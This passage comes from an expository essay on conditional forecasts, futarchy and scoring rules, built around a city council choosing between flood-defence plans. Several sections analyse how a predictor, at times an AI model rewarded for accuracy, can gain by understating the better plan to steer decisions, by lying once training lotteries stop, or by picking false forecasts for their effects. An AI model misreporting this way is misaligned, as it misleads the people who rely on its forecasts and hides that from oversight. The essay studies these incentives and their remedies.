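In the Covid example, every forecast of a single number was wrong because policy makers reacted to it. Suppose the forecaster instead announces that infections will certainly be high without social distancing and low with it. The policy makers choose distancing, and infections stay low, as forecast. The forecast for no distancing is also correct, although nobody will observe that outcome. Climate scientists already make forecasts of this kind when they project global temperatures separately for several air pollution scenarios.

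Their first theorem gives the condition under which a forecaster can count on this knowing only a causal diagram, whose arrows show what can influence what. A correct conditional forecast exists in every world that fits the diagram if and only if the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. The action does this if the forecast influences the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If some path stays open, at least one world that fits the diagram has no correct forecast, though other worlds may have one.

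The informal argument did not account for a common influence on the action and the outcome. Such an influence causes many problems, but the two original assumptions are also doubtful.

### Actions that leave something open

Hudson illustrates the problem of vague actions with a person who is choosing between pizza and a burger for lunch, and asks a predictor how they will rate each meal afterwards. The option "a burger" leaves the restaurant open, so a predictor that scores better on predictable meals could use its forecast to nudge the person towards a place where the burgers are always the same. Naming the restaurant gives the predictor less room to do this, and naming the dish as well reduces it further.

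"Build plan A" is vaguer than "eat a burger" because it leaves open whether the city will maintain what it builds. Suppose plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 if the city maintains its pumps and 0.3 if it doesn't, and the council pays for maintenance only if it expects the plan to succeed more often than not. Then whichever of 0.6 and 0.3 the predictor announces will be correct. Both beat plan B's 0.25, so the council builds plan A either way. But the expected logarithmic score is higher for a forecast of 0.3 (−0.611) than for 0.6 (−0.673). A predictor rewarded for accuracy therefore does better by announcing 0.3, and the city neglects the pumps, even though the forecast was conditional and honest.

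The council could ask for separate forecasts for plan A with and without maintenance. That would settle one unspecified detail, but others would remain, such as the contractor, the schedule and the next council's budget, and specifying each one multiplies the number of forecasts that somebody has to read. Hudson suggests that a detailed enough description may make the remaining influence too small to matter. This is plausible for a decision about lunch, but harder to believe for flood defences that a city will run for decades.

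### Other ways for a forecast to act

If the council publishes a forecast that plan A will cost 80 million, contractors that would have bid 60 million have a reason to bid closer to 80 million. Tying the forecast to plan A doesn't prevent this, because the forecast still affects the cost through the contractors' bids.

A forecast can also change how the council behaves without changing its choice. Officials who hear that plan A has a 0.9 chance of success may supervise the work less closely than officials who hear 0.5. Heitzig's start-up founder faces the same problem, because "if I start the company" doesn't specify how hard she and her staff will work.

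Boeken and colleagues allow the condition to cover several variables, so a question can sometimes block these routes by including them in the condition. The council could ask what plan A will cost if firms submit sealed bids before anyone publishes the forecast, and then make sure that they do. It has less control over whether it becomes complacent. Boeken and colleagues also mention Covid forecasters who predicted only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect, but that wouldn't help a council whose plan takes years to carry out.

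### "If we choose plan A" and "if plan A were built"

These two phrases sound alike, but the correct number can be different for each, because situations in which the council chooses plan A may differ from other situations in ways that plan A did not cause.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, uses vitamin D to explain the difference between conditional and causal probabilities. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only slightly, if at all. The 56% comes from conditional probabilities, written P(Y | A). Somebody deciding whether to take vitamin D needs P(Y | do(A)), the probability of Y if they bring A about.

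The gap could mislead the council. Suppose the river banks are equally likely to be sound or weak. The predictor knows how well each plan works on each kind of bank, but doesn't know which kind the city has. The council's engineers have inspected the banks and told only the council what they found. The council is afraid of weak banks, so it chooses plan A, the more thorough plan, with probability 0.9 if the banks are weak and 0.1 if they are sound.

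| | Success on sound banks | Success on weak banks | Success if the city builds it regardless | Success given that the council chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Plan B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

Plan A is more likely to succeed on both kinds of bank. But the council mostly chooses it when the banks are weak, so its probability of success given that choice is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34. Plan B's is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41. Both are correct probabilities of success given that the council chooses the plan, but a council that compared them would pick plan B, the worse plan.

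If the council built plan B because of these forecasts and ignored its engineers, the plan would succeed with probability 0.25, not 0.41, since the choice would no longer be evidence about the banks. The correct forecast therefore depends on how much weight the council gives it, which is another case of performativity. This is why the theorem has to rule out anything that influences both the action and the outcome.

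The hidden factor can also be the chooser's state of mind. Dynomight imagines bets on the risk of nuclear war if the American president sends the military to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The order would itself be risky, but it would also be evidence that the president was in a mood to do other dangerous things, and the bets would reflect both.

### The dispute over conditional markets

Most of the debate about this problem concerns *futarchy*, a proposal to govern by prediction markets. People bet on how well things will go under each policy, the government adopts the policy whose bets have the best price, and the organisers refund all bets on the others. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to an article he published in 1999.

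Dynomight credits Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) with the first fully general statement of the objection. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) made the same point by comparing conditional markets to observational studies. The 2025 version adds an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). After a week of trading, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds the bets on the other coin.

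Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for a contract on coin B, because that contract pays if other traders find out that B always lands heads. If they find out that it always lands tails, the contract's price collapses and everyone who bought it gets a refund.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this. Suppose the organisers refund every bet if the final price is below some threshold. Two traders who agree about what happens above the threshold should then pay the same price, even if they disagree about how well the policy would work in the cases below it. Similarly, if people score a predictor only on the chosen action, its beliefs about plan A in cases where the council rejects plan A don't affect its reward.

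Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, tried the coin example with real traders, who knew they would learn the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, reports that they pushed coin B to about 90%. It describes the case as artificial and compares it to gerrymandering in a republic, which is something to guard against but no reason to give up the system. It also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which traders picked each move by market price and won four games to three, though luck alone would produce a result like that about half the time.

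Evidence from real organisations is thin. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, an essay that sides with the critics, cites markets that Ford ran in the mid-2000s to predict whether customers would like particular car features if the company tested them. Low and middling prices were far too optimistic. The essay suggests that traders probably assumed any odd feature Ford bothered to test must have some merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers, and it may have cancelled the bets on those features instead of settling them at zero. If so, the prices were less wrong than they looked. The essay acknowledges that the evidence is limited.

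Hanson accepts the arithmetic of the coins but attributes the bias to information that arrives after prices form and before somebody decides. If no information arrives in between, the bias disappears. Dynomight acknowledged in August 2025 that the prices in Bailey's test were right by the time the market closed, but proposed a version in which they would not be. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B, so either event is equally likely to come first. A bet on B therefore counts with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795 and pays with probability 0.59, which makes it worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents, until the truth comes out. If the market closes before then, the organiser flips B, the worse coin. Hanson concedes this case too. He proposes holding a separate market each day with three options, coin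 A, coin B and waiting, so that every choice uses only what traders know that day.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives the general rule that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision is based on information that the prices don't reflect. He thinks serious cases are rare and recommends either letting the market decide directly or letting the decision makers trade.

*Futarchy is parasitic* disputes this with a hypothetical proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would do slight harm, but traders might believe that the market will approve such a waste only if the economy is strong. Bets on approval would then pay off mainly in good times, so their price would rise and the city would build the statue. A trader who bet on the statue's true effect would lose money. This can happen without an outsider who has secret knowledge,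 because the final price combines what many traders know, and each trader therefore learns something from the decision. The essay argues that the bias is worst when traders are most uncertain, which is when a market would be most useful.

No one knows whether traders would settle on such beliefs, but the logic holds. The problem mostly doesn't affect a single predictor, though, because if the council decides by the forecasts alone, its choice can't reveal anything the predictor didn't already know.

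### What the council can do about it

The simplest remedy is to show the predictor the engineers' report. The forecasts for plans A and B then become 0.30 and 0.05 if the banks are weak, or 0.70 and 0.45 if they are sound, so plan A has the higher forecast either way. This works for anything officials can write down, but not for hunches. If the council prefers plan B only because it wants to save the old quarter, its choice is not evidence about the river banks and doesn't distort the forecasts.

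If the report isn't ready, the council could use an idea from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* (2026) and have people bet now on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision. His example is an American election with a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil beforehand. Oil would raise growth under either party and help the Republicans win. Growth would be three points higher under the Democrats with or without oil, but ordinary conditional prices put it at 5.3% under the Democrats and 3.9% under the Republicans, because a Republican win suggests that oil was found. By election eve everyone will know whether it was, so today's forecasts of those later prices are 6.25% and 3.25%, which differ by the correct three points.

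The council could likewise ask what the predictor expects to forecast for each plan once the inspection results are public. In the example, the answers would average 0.5 and 0.25. People could check both answers, but only against the later forecasts, which will exist for both plans. Alexander notes that anything still hidden just before the decision can distort the result.

Choosing at random also works, because a coin toss has no connection with the state of the banks. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, on a double one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. Forecasts conditional on the double one then measure the policy's effect. The council has to ask specifically about the cases the coin decides. If it tosses a coin for 5% of decisions but still asks about "choosing plan A", the forecasts barely move, to 0.35 for A and 0.40 for B. It would need to toss for about 22% of decisions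 before the forecasts favored plan A. *Futarchy is parasitic* makes the same point against Hanson's more recent suggestion that a government should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept.

Manipulating a market is cheap if bets count only when a coin toss decides the action. According to the essay, if bets count 1% of the time and officials follow the price in 80% of the remaining cases, a firm could risk nearly 160 times the value of a government contract on pushing the price its way and still expect a profit. The coin remains independent of everything else whatever officials do the rest of the time, so the essay is wrong to conclude that the estimates stop being causal once officials act on them. An AI predictor has no contract to win, so manipulation is a worry only if it has some other stake in the choice. But the city would still sometimes have to build the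 worse plan because of a coin toss.

Asking the causal question directly would be easier, but it wouldn't change the reward. The question would be how likely plan A is to succeed if the city builds it, whatever the engineers found, and a predictor that understands the river could answer 0.5. But if the council keeps using its engineers' private reports, plan A will succeed in about 34% of the cases in which anyone builds it, so over many such decisions a predictor that answers 0.34 will score better than one that answers 0.5.

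## Why one predictor scored for accuracy can gain by lying

Suppose the council has dealt with all these problems. It has described both plans in full, and its engineers know nothing that the predictor doesn't. Honest conditional forecasts, 0.5 for plan A and 0.25 for plan B, would then lead the council to choose plan A. A predictor that aims for a high score still has a reason to lie, because nobody will test its forecast for the plan the council rejects.

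### A lie that leaves no trace

The council builds whichever plan has the higher forecast probability of success, and the predictor knows this. Its reward is the logarithmic score of its forecast for that plan. If it honestly reports 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, the council builds A and the predictor's expected score is −0.693. If it instead lowers its report for A to 0.2, the council builds B and the expected score rises to −0.562. The quadratic rule also favors the lie, with an expected score of about −0.19, compared with −0.25 for honesty. Othman and Sandholm gave the first formal analysis of this problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010).

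The lie doesn't lower the predictor's score, because only the forecast for the plan that gets built is scored. Any report for A below 0.25 would get plan B built. The predictor could also get B built by exaggerating B's chances, but that would make the scored forecast less accurate.

Checking the predictor's record wouldn't expose the lie. If a hundred councils faced this choice and consulted it, plan B would succeed for about 25 of them, just as it had forecast. Its calibration would look perfect, yet each council would have given up half its chance of a dry city centre. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action the principal might take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the actions the principal will not take. The lying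 predictor is observationally correct, and no data will ever show that it is counterfactually wrong. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who falsely predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. Drivers switch to a road where traffic is easy to predict, and the forecaster scores well there.

Sometimes the predictor scores best by being honest. If plan A would succeed with probability 0.9 and plan B with 0.75, the better plan is also the more predictable one, and the predictor has no reason to hide it. With two plans and a rule that treats success and failure alike, the predictor gains by lying when the two probabilities of success add up to less than 1, so the council should worry most when its options are poor. Adding options can make the problem worse. If the list also includes a plan C with a 0.01 chance of success, the predictor's best policy is to rate A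 and B even lower than C, because an honest forecast for C has an expected score of −0.056. A real council that heard three such forecasts would probably build nothing and look for another adviser, but it would not detect smaller lies.

### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Ideally, a reward scheme would be strictly proper for the whole list of forecasts, so that any false number lowered the expected reward. No scheme can do this if the principal's choice is deterministic, meaning that the forecasts completely determine it. Suppose two predictors agree about plan A but disagree about plan B. A report that makes the council build A for certain earns both predictors the same expected reward, because B is never built. The same report is then best for both, even though it can't match both predictors' beliefs.

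Othman and Sandholm therefore use a weaker standard, *quasi-strict propriety*. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give the definition in a form that also handles ties. A scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper for a decision rule if it meets two conditions:

- No report has a higher expected score than the honest one.
- A report has a strictly lower expected score if it misstates the probabilities for any action that the principal might take after hearing it.

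The predictor may still report anything about the other actions, as long as this doesn't raise its score. Othman and Sandholm's original definition was slightly too strict about ties. If both plans have a true probability of 0.5, a predictor that reports 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other harms neither its own score nor the council, but Chen and Kash point out that the original definition counts this as a failure.

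The theorem is that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when there is one predictor and the principal always takes the action whose forecast it likes best. A scoring rule is symmetric if swapping the labels of the outcomes, or of the actions, doesn't change the scores.

For two actions and two outcomes, the proof takes four steps:

1. The honest predictor's expected score can depend only on the chosen plan's true probability of success, *q*. If it also depended on the rejected plan, the predictor could sometimes gain by misreporting that plan. Call this expected score *g*(*q*). By symmetry it is the same function for A and B.
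2. Misreporting the chosen plan must lower the score, so *g* is strictly convex, as it is for any strictly proper rule.
3. The predictor can always get the worse plan built by understating the better one, and it then earns *g* at the worse plan's probability. Honesty is best only if that is never an improvement, so *g* must never fall as *q* rises.
4. A rule that treats success and failure alike has *g*(0.25) = *g*(0.75). If *g* never falls, it must be flat between those two points, and a flat stretch is not strictly convex. This contradicts step 2.

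The contradiction depends on every assumption. Othman and Sandholm found a quasi-strictly proper rule by dropping symmetry and giving a higher score when the chosen action succeeds. Hudson keeps symmetry but adds a second predictor and uses zero-sum scoring.

In the example so far, the predictor tells the truth about the plan that the city builds, but under other decision rules it may lie about that plan too. Suppose plan B is cheaper, and the council builds it only if its forecast is at least 0.4 and the forecast for A is at most 0.4. Honest forecasts lead to plan A and an expected quadratic score of −0.25. If the predictor reports 0.4 for both, the city builds B. The forecast for B is wrong by 0.15, but B is so much easier to predict that the expected score is still higher, at −0.21.

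Boeken and colleagues generalize this example into an impossibility theorem. It covers every ordinary scoring rule under which some false forecast of an easily predicted event scores better than the truth about a harder one. The logarithmic and quadratic rules both meet this condition. For any such rule, they construct a principal who takes the easily predicted action only after hearing one particular false forecast about it. The predictor then scores best by giving a forecast that is wrong even about the action taken. The theorem holds even though the forecast does not affect the outcome of any given action, and whether the principal chooses deterministically or partly at random. In the example with the cheaper plan, if the principal tosses a coin in a third of all decisions, the lie still scores better than the truth, at about −0.22 against −0.24.

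The theorem applies only to scoring rules that must work for every possible principal, so it does not rule out a rule fitted to one known way of deciding.

### The same problem in a market

In the decision markets that economists usually analyse, many forecasters take turns revising a public list with one forecast for each action. The principal uses the final list to choose an action. Each forecaster is scored only on their forecast for that action, and earns that score minus the score of the forecast they replaced.

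*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she left the wind forecast as it was. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the market's overestimate.

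She profits from lying under any scoring rule that penalises false forecasts, because honesty earns her exactly zero and the lie earns her the difference in score between a true and a false forecast for solar. Even an asymmetric rule that works for a single predictor fails here. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty optimal in a decision market where the decision-maker always takes the best-looking action.

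A lone predictor is tempted to lie because it gains from whichever action is easiest to predict, while a market forecaster gains from the action on which earlier forecasters made the biggest mistake. The market forecaster can gain by lying, without the hidden information that distorted the conditional markets for coins.

### Choosing at random and weighting the score

Chen and colleagues found a way to restore honesty in their 2011 paper. The principal chooses at random, gives every action some chance, and divides the score by the probability of the action it took. If *d* is the probability that the principal takes action *a*, and *p* is the forecast for that action, then

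reward = S(*p*, outcome) / *d*.

An action that is unlikely to be chosen rarely contributes to the reward, but its score counts for proportionally more when it does. In the expected reward, each action's score is multiplied by its probability *d* and divided by *d*, so the probability cancels. The expected reward is therefore the sum of all the actions' expected scores, as if the city could build every plan and check every forecast. The predictor can still influence which plan the city is likely to build, but it gains nothing by doing so.

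Suppose the council builds the better-looking plan with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected logarithmic reward for an honest prediction and for the lie.

| Report | Always build the better-looking plan | Random choice, ordinary score | Random choice, weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for A, 0.25 for B | −0.693 | −0.680 | −1.255 |
| 0.2 for A, 0.25 for B | −0.562 | −0.598 | −1.479 |

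Randomness alone doesn't stop the predictor from gaining by lying. With the weights, the lie lowers its score by 0.223, the same amount that a forecast of 0.2 for plan A would lose if the city were certain to build A.

Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will concentrate on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing the mark on the chosen question by its chance, so that each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole exam.

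The 2011 paper proves that a decision market can be strictly proper only if every action has a positive probability, whatever the final forecasts are. A single predictor allows a small exception, as in a rule from Chen and Kash. The principal chooses each action with a probability proportional to its forecast chance of success, so an action is ruled out only if its forecast is exactly zero. With a suitable scoring rule this is strictly proper, but the council would build plan B a third of the time, and the overall chance of success would fall from 0.5 to about 0.42. Chen and colleagues prove that in every such exception, any forecast that rules out an action has others arbitrarily close to it that leave every action possible.

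The council can reduce that loss further by reading the forecasts before it sets the probabilities, then giving plan B a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. For this to work, the predictor only has to expect that every plan has some chance of being chosen and that the council will weight the score correctly.

### What the lottery demands

If the lottery picks plan B, the city must actually build it, even though everyone involved now believes it is the worse plan. Chen and colleagues themselves call this "certainly not ideal and possibly noncredible", and Hudson objects that people often can't commit to an action that is bad enough. No council would enter a plan in a lottery if the forecast was that it would burst a dam. The predictor can therefore lie by forecasting that plan A would burst the dam, because the council will then strike plan A from the lottery and nobody will test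 the forecast. This makes the scheme least reliable for high-stakes decisions, since people are least willing to test a forecast of disaster.

The council must also know the real probability of building each plan, and Hudson notes that it may not. Suppose the weights assume that the worse-looking plan has a 0.1 chance of being built, but when the lottery picks it, officials go through with it only one time in five and otherwise build the favourite. Its real chance is then 0.02. The honest report now has an expected reward of −0.867 and the lie −0.796, so the predictor again gains by lying. Estimating the probabilities from past decisions may not solve this. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the weighted score without bias when the probabilities are unknown.

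Making the bad action very unlikely creates a different problem. If plan B has a one in a thousand chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by a thousand, so a forecast of 0.25 followed by a success would earn about −1,386 instead of −1.386. For a principal who pays human forecasters, the 2011 paper proves that the worst possible loss grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, so a limited budget means accepting some minimum chance of a bad choice. The guarantee also assumes that forecasters care only about their average reward, and a cautious person might not accept such a gamble. The budget limit doesn't apply to an AI, but its developers would see a useful example of plan B only once in a thousand decisions. As Hudson points out, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

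The lottery may be necessary only in training, which would answer much of this. Developers could run it on simulated decisions, or on small and reversible ones, where choosing the worse option does little harm. They could give the bad options a substantial chance there, record the exact probabilities and collect as many examples as they need. After training, the council would simply build the best-looking plan. This is the most practical form of the idea, but the mathematical guarantee that honesty scores best holds only while the lottery runs. Once it stops, the council is relying on the model to remain as honest about large decisions as it was about small ones. A model that had learned to seek a high score, and could tell that the lottery was over, would again have a reason to lie.

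### Scoring only the error

The other remedy for a lone predictor is to change what the score measures, rather than how the principal chooses. Under the quadratic rule, the predictor gains from plan B only through the term −*q*(1 − *q*), which measures how predictable the outcome is. If the principal could remove that term and penalise only the squared error (*p* − *q*)², an honest forecast would have zero penalty on any plan, and the predictor would gain nothing by steering the choice.

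The principal doesn't know *q*, of course, or it wouldn't need a predictor. But Boeken and colleagues show that an estimate of the error will do, provided that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average. Suppose the city tries a plan *n* times and a fraction *m* of the trials succeed. For the quadratic rule, the penalty is

(*m* − *p*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1).

The first term compares the forecast with the observed success rate. On average this exaggerates the error, because the observed rate also varies by luck. The second term subtracts the average effect of that luck. Two trials are enough to calculate this effect. The table shows the penalties for honest forecasts.

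| Result of two trials | Plan A: penalty | Plan A: probability | Plan B: penalty | Plan B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| One succeeds | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.1875 | 0.3750 |
| Both fail | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

The average penalty is zero for both plans, so an honest predictor no longer scores better on average if the city builds plan B. Unlike dividing by probabilities, this method doesn't require the principal to know how likely they were to choose each plan. The underlying theorem also applies to forecasts that affect outcomes in other ways, as long as some observationally correct forecast exists.

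It doesn't make the predictor report honestly on plan A. If the council always builds the better-looking plan, a predictor that reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B again has an average penalty of zero, because its forecast for B is correct. The predictor has no reason either to tell this lie or to avoid it. Honesty about every action is strictly best only if the principal gives each one some chance of being chosen, so the council would again need a lottery, although it could now run one without knowing the exact odds.

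The estimate is also noisy. Boeken and colleagues simulated a correct forecaster and one whose forecasts for both plans were 0.2 too high, and confirmed that the estimate is right on average even in small samples. But the true penalty for being wrong by 0.2 is only 0.04, while a single pair of trials can move an honest forecaster's penalty for plan A by 0.25 in either direction. A developer would need well over a hundred pairs to tell the two forecasters apart reliably. The noise doesn't change the incentive, but it would slow training.

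The hardest condition to meet is that the trials must repeat the same gamble. A hospital that treats thousands of similar patients might come close. But a city builds its flood defences only once, and pooling its results with those of other cities would again give the predictor an incentive to steer their choices. Suppose two cities try plan A, which has a 0.2 chance of success in one and 0.8 in the other, and the predictor gives a single forecast of 0.5, the correct average. Its expected penalty is −0.09, lower than the zero it would get for an honest forecast of a plan that works equally well everywhere. A predictor scored this way would gain by steering cities towards the plan with the most uneven results.

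## Rewarding the predictor by how well things turn out

Weighted lotteries and penalties based only on error are both meant to make the predictor indifferent to which plan the city builds. The council could instead give the predictor a stake in the plan's success, so that it gains most when the city builds the best one. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, which adds to the score when the chosen action succeeds, is an early example. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows what all such reward schemes have in common and how much they can achieve.

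### Shares in the result

A *decision scoring rule* rewards an adviser according to its report and the result of the action the principal then takes. The rule is proper if the adviser earns the highest expected reward by recommending the action that is best for the principal and forecasting its results honestly. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project.

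In the simplest case, the predictor gets one free share, which pays 1 if the city's plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the predictor forecasts honestly, the city builds plan A and the expected reward is 0.5. If it understates A's chances so that the city builds B, the expected reward falls to 0.25, although the same lie raised its logarithmic score.

But a free share gives the predictor no reason to get the numbers right. A report of 0.9 for plan A would also get A built and earn 0.5. To find out A's real chances, the council can sell shares at a rising price. The price per share starts at zero and rises in proportion to the amount bought, reaching 1 when the predictor owns a whole share. A predictor that gives the plan an even chance values a share at 0.5, so it stops buying when the price reaches 0.5, at which point it owns half a share. The council can therefore infer the predictor's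 belief from how much it buys.

Nobody has to trade anything for this to work. The predictor states a probability *p* for the plan that the city builds, and receives

reward = *p* × *y* − *p*²/2,

where *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first term is what its shares pay and the second is what they cost. The table gives the expected rewards when the predictor reports 0.25 for plan B.

| Report for plan A | Plan built | One free share | Shares at rising prices |
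|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | A | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.250 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.500 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | A | 0.500 | 0.045 |

The prices must be the same for every plan. If shares in plan B were cheaper, the predictor might earn more from B even though it is the worse plan.

Doubling this reward gives *y* − (*p* − *y*)², which is the quadratic score plus one point for success. A bonus of half a point would be enough to make the predictor honest about plans A and B. But if the council's options had success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01, an honest predictor would expect a score of −0.06, while one that misled the council into choosing the second plan would expect about −0.005. One point is the smallest bonus that removes the incentive to mislead for every pair of probabilities. No finite bonus does this for the logarithmic rule, because its expected score rises ever more steeply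 as a plan's probability of success approaches zero.

Shares also work when only the council has seen some of the information, such as the engineers' report on the river banks. The predictor recommends one plan in case the banks are sound and another in case they are weak, and it holds separate shares for each case that reward it only if that case is true. It therefore has an incentive to recommend the best plan for each. The council can also use an ordinary scoring rule to reward it for predicting what the engineers found, because no recommendation can change the state of the banks.

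A principal who hires a human expert has to decide what share of the profit to offer, because research takes effort and the principal pays for it. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (2020), consider a principal who doesn't know what an expert could find out or how much effort that would take. In that case, the contract with the smallest worst-case regret gives a single expert half the profit. An AI's reward is only a number in a training run, so the council would give up nothing by rewarding it.

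People may also dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75. An honest report pays 93.75 after a success and 43.75 after a failure, or 81.25 on average. A cautious analyst might prefer to report 0.5, which under the same quadratic scoring formula would pay 75 whether the project succeeded or failed.

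### When there are more than two outcomes

If a plan can only succeed or fail, its expected value determines the whole forecast. Suppose instead that the council distinguishes a dry centre, worth 1, from minor flooding, worth 0.5, and serious flooding, worth 0. Plan A's true probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so its expected value is still 0.5. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 has the same expected value but understates the risk of serious flooding by two thirds.

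No proper decision scoring rule can penalise this lie. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly motivate a single expert to reveal the best action and its expected value to the principal, but nothing more about the outcomes.

To see why, suppose a rule gave a higher expected reward for an honest forecast of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 than for an honest forecast of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which has the same expected value. A plan with the first set of probabilities would still get a higher reward if it were made very slightly worse, so the predictor would recommend it over a better plan. A proper rule must therefore give the same expected reward for honest forecasts with equal expected values. Now suppose the report stays fixed while the true probabilities vary along a straight line that keeps the expected value the same. The expected reward for an honest forecast stays constant. The expected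 reward for the fixed report changes linearly, never exceeds the honest reward, and equals it where the report is true. If that point is partway along the line, the reward for the fixed report must be constant too, because any slope would take it above the honest reward on one side. The false report therefore earns as much as the truth. This holds for any false report that doesn't rule out something that could happen.

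Chen and colleagues reach a related result by starting from the principal's preferences. In the second half of their 2014 paper, the principal asks one expert to recommend an action and may, for example, offer the expert a percentage of the profit from a solar or wind investment. As under any proper scoring rule, an honest expert's expected score is a convex function of the probabilities. If that function also ranks forecasts as the principal does, an expert who wants a high score will recommend the principal's favourite action. Chen and colleagues prove that such a rule exists exactly when some convex function that is smooth enough for the construction ranks forecasts as the principal does.

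A principal who maximises expected value meets this condition, because expected value is linear and linear functions are convex. But suppose each plan would protect only one side of the river, and the council would rather toss a coin than openly favour either side. No convex function can rank the coin toss above both plans, so no recommendation rule would work for this council.

If the function is strictly convex, the predictor also has to forecast the results of the recommended action honestly. A principal with such a function values predictability for its own sake, so the predictor's bias toward predictable plans does no harm.

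Chen and colleagues left open how to reward several experts at once. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their share-based reward to that case and find that no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, unless the other experts' information already limits what that expert could usefully say. An adviser who bet against the project, as traders do when they sell a company's shares short, would have a reason to recommend a bad plan.

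### Adding a small reward for accuracy

The council can get a full forecast from one predictor if it knows that the best plan is ahead by some minimum margin. Boeken and colleagues pay the predictor the value of the result plus a small reward for accuracy:

reward = value of the result + Δ × S(forecast, outcome).

Here S is a strictly proper score scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the constant Δ is smaller than the difference in expected value between any two plans. A gain in accuracy can therefore never make up for a worse plan.

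Plan A's expected value exceeds plan B's by 0.25, so the council could set Δ at 0.2. The predictor would then earn at most 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 if B were built, but 0.5 from A's results alone if A were built. Its expected reward is therefore higher with A, and describing A correctly now raises that reward further. With a scaled quadratic score, the forecast that hid the risk of serious flooding lowers the predictor's expected reward from 0.634 to 0.610. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer, because their rules must work even when two plans are almost equally good.

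The council may be wrong about the margin. Suppose there is also a plan C, with a 0.95 chance of minor flooding and a 0.05 chance of serious flooding. Its expected value is 0.475, slightly below A's, but its outcome is so predictable that an honest forecast would earn about 0.666. The predictor would therefore steer the council to C. The damage is limited, because under the formula the predictor never gains by recommending a plan that is worse than the best by more than Δ. A cautious council could therefore set Δ very low and accept the small loss.

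The incentive for accuracy is weak. If Δ is 0.02, hiding the risk of serious flooding lowers the predictor's reward by only 0.0024 on average, while the result itself can change that reward by as much as 1. A developer would need a great many examples to train a model on such a weak signal.

### Good results from false forecasts

Rewarding results also changes which forecast the predictor gives when the forecast influences more than the choice of plan. In the earlier pump example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.6 for plan A were both self-fulfilling, and a predictor scored for accuracy gave 0.3. A predictor rewarded according to the result would give 0.6, which the council would also prefer.

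Boeken and colleagues show that, in general, if the reward equals the principal's utility, the forecasts with the highest expected reward are the ones that serve the principal best, however they affect events. They present this as a solution to the problem of accurate forecasts that harm patients. A model rewarded for how long patients live would not get a higher reward by steering a cancer centre away from giving radiotherapy to the patients it helps most.

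But the most useful forecast may be false. Suppose officials who hear a forecast of 0.3 for plan A supervise the contractors so closely that its real chance rises to 0.6, while a forecast of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. With a free share, the predictor earns more by announcing 0.3. With shares at rising prices, it still earns more from the false forecast (0.135) than from the honest one (0.125). The city gets better flood defences, but the predictor now chooses its forecasts for their effect on the world, which is what people hoped to avoid by using a predictor instead of an agent.

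### Advisers with interests of their own

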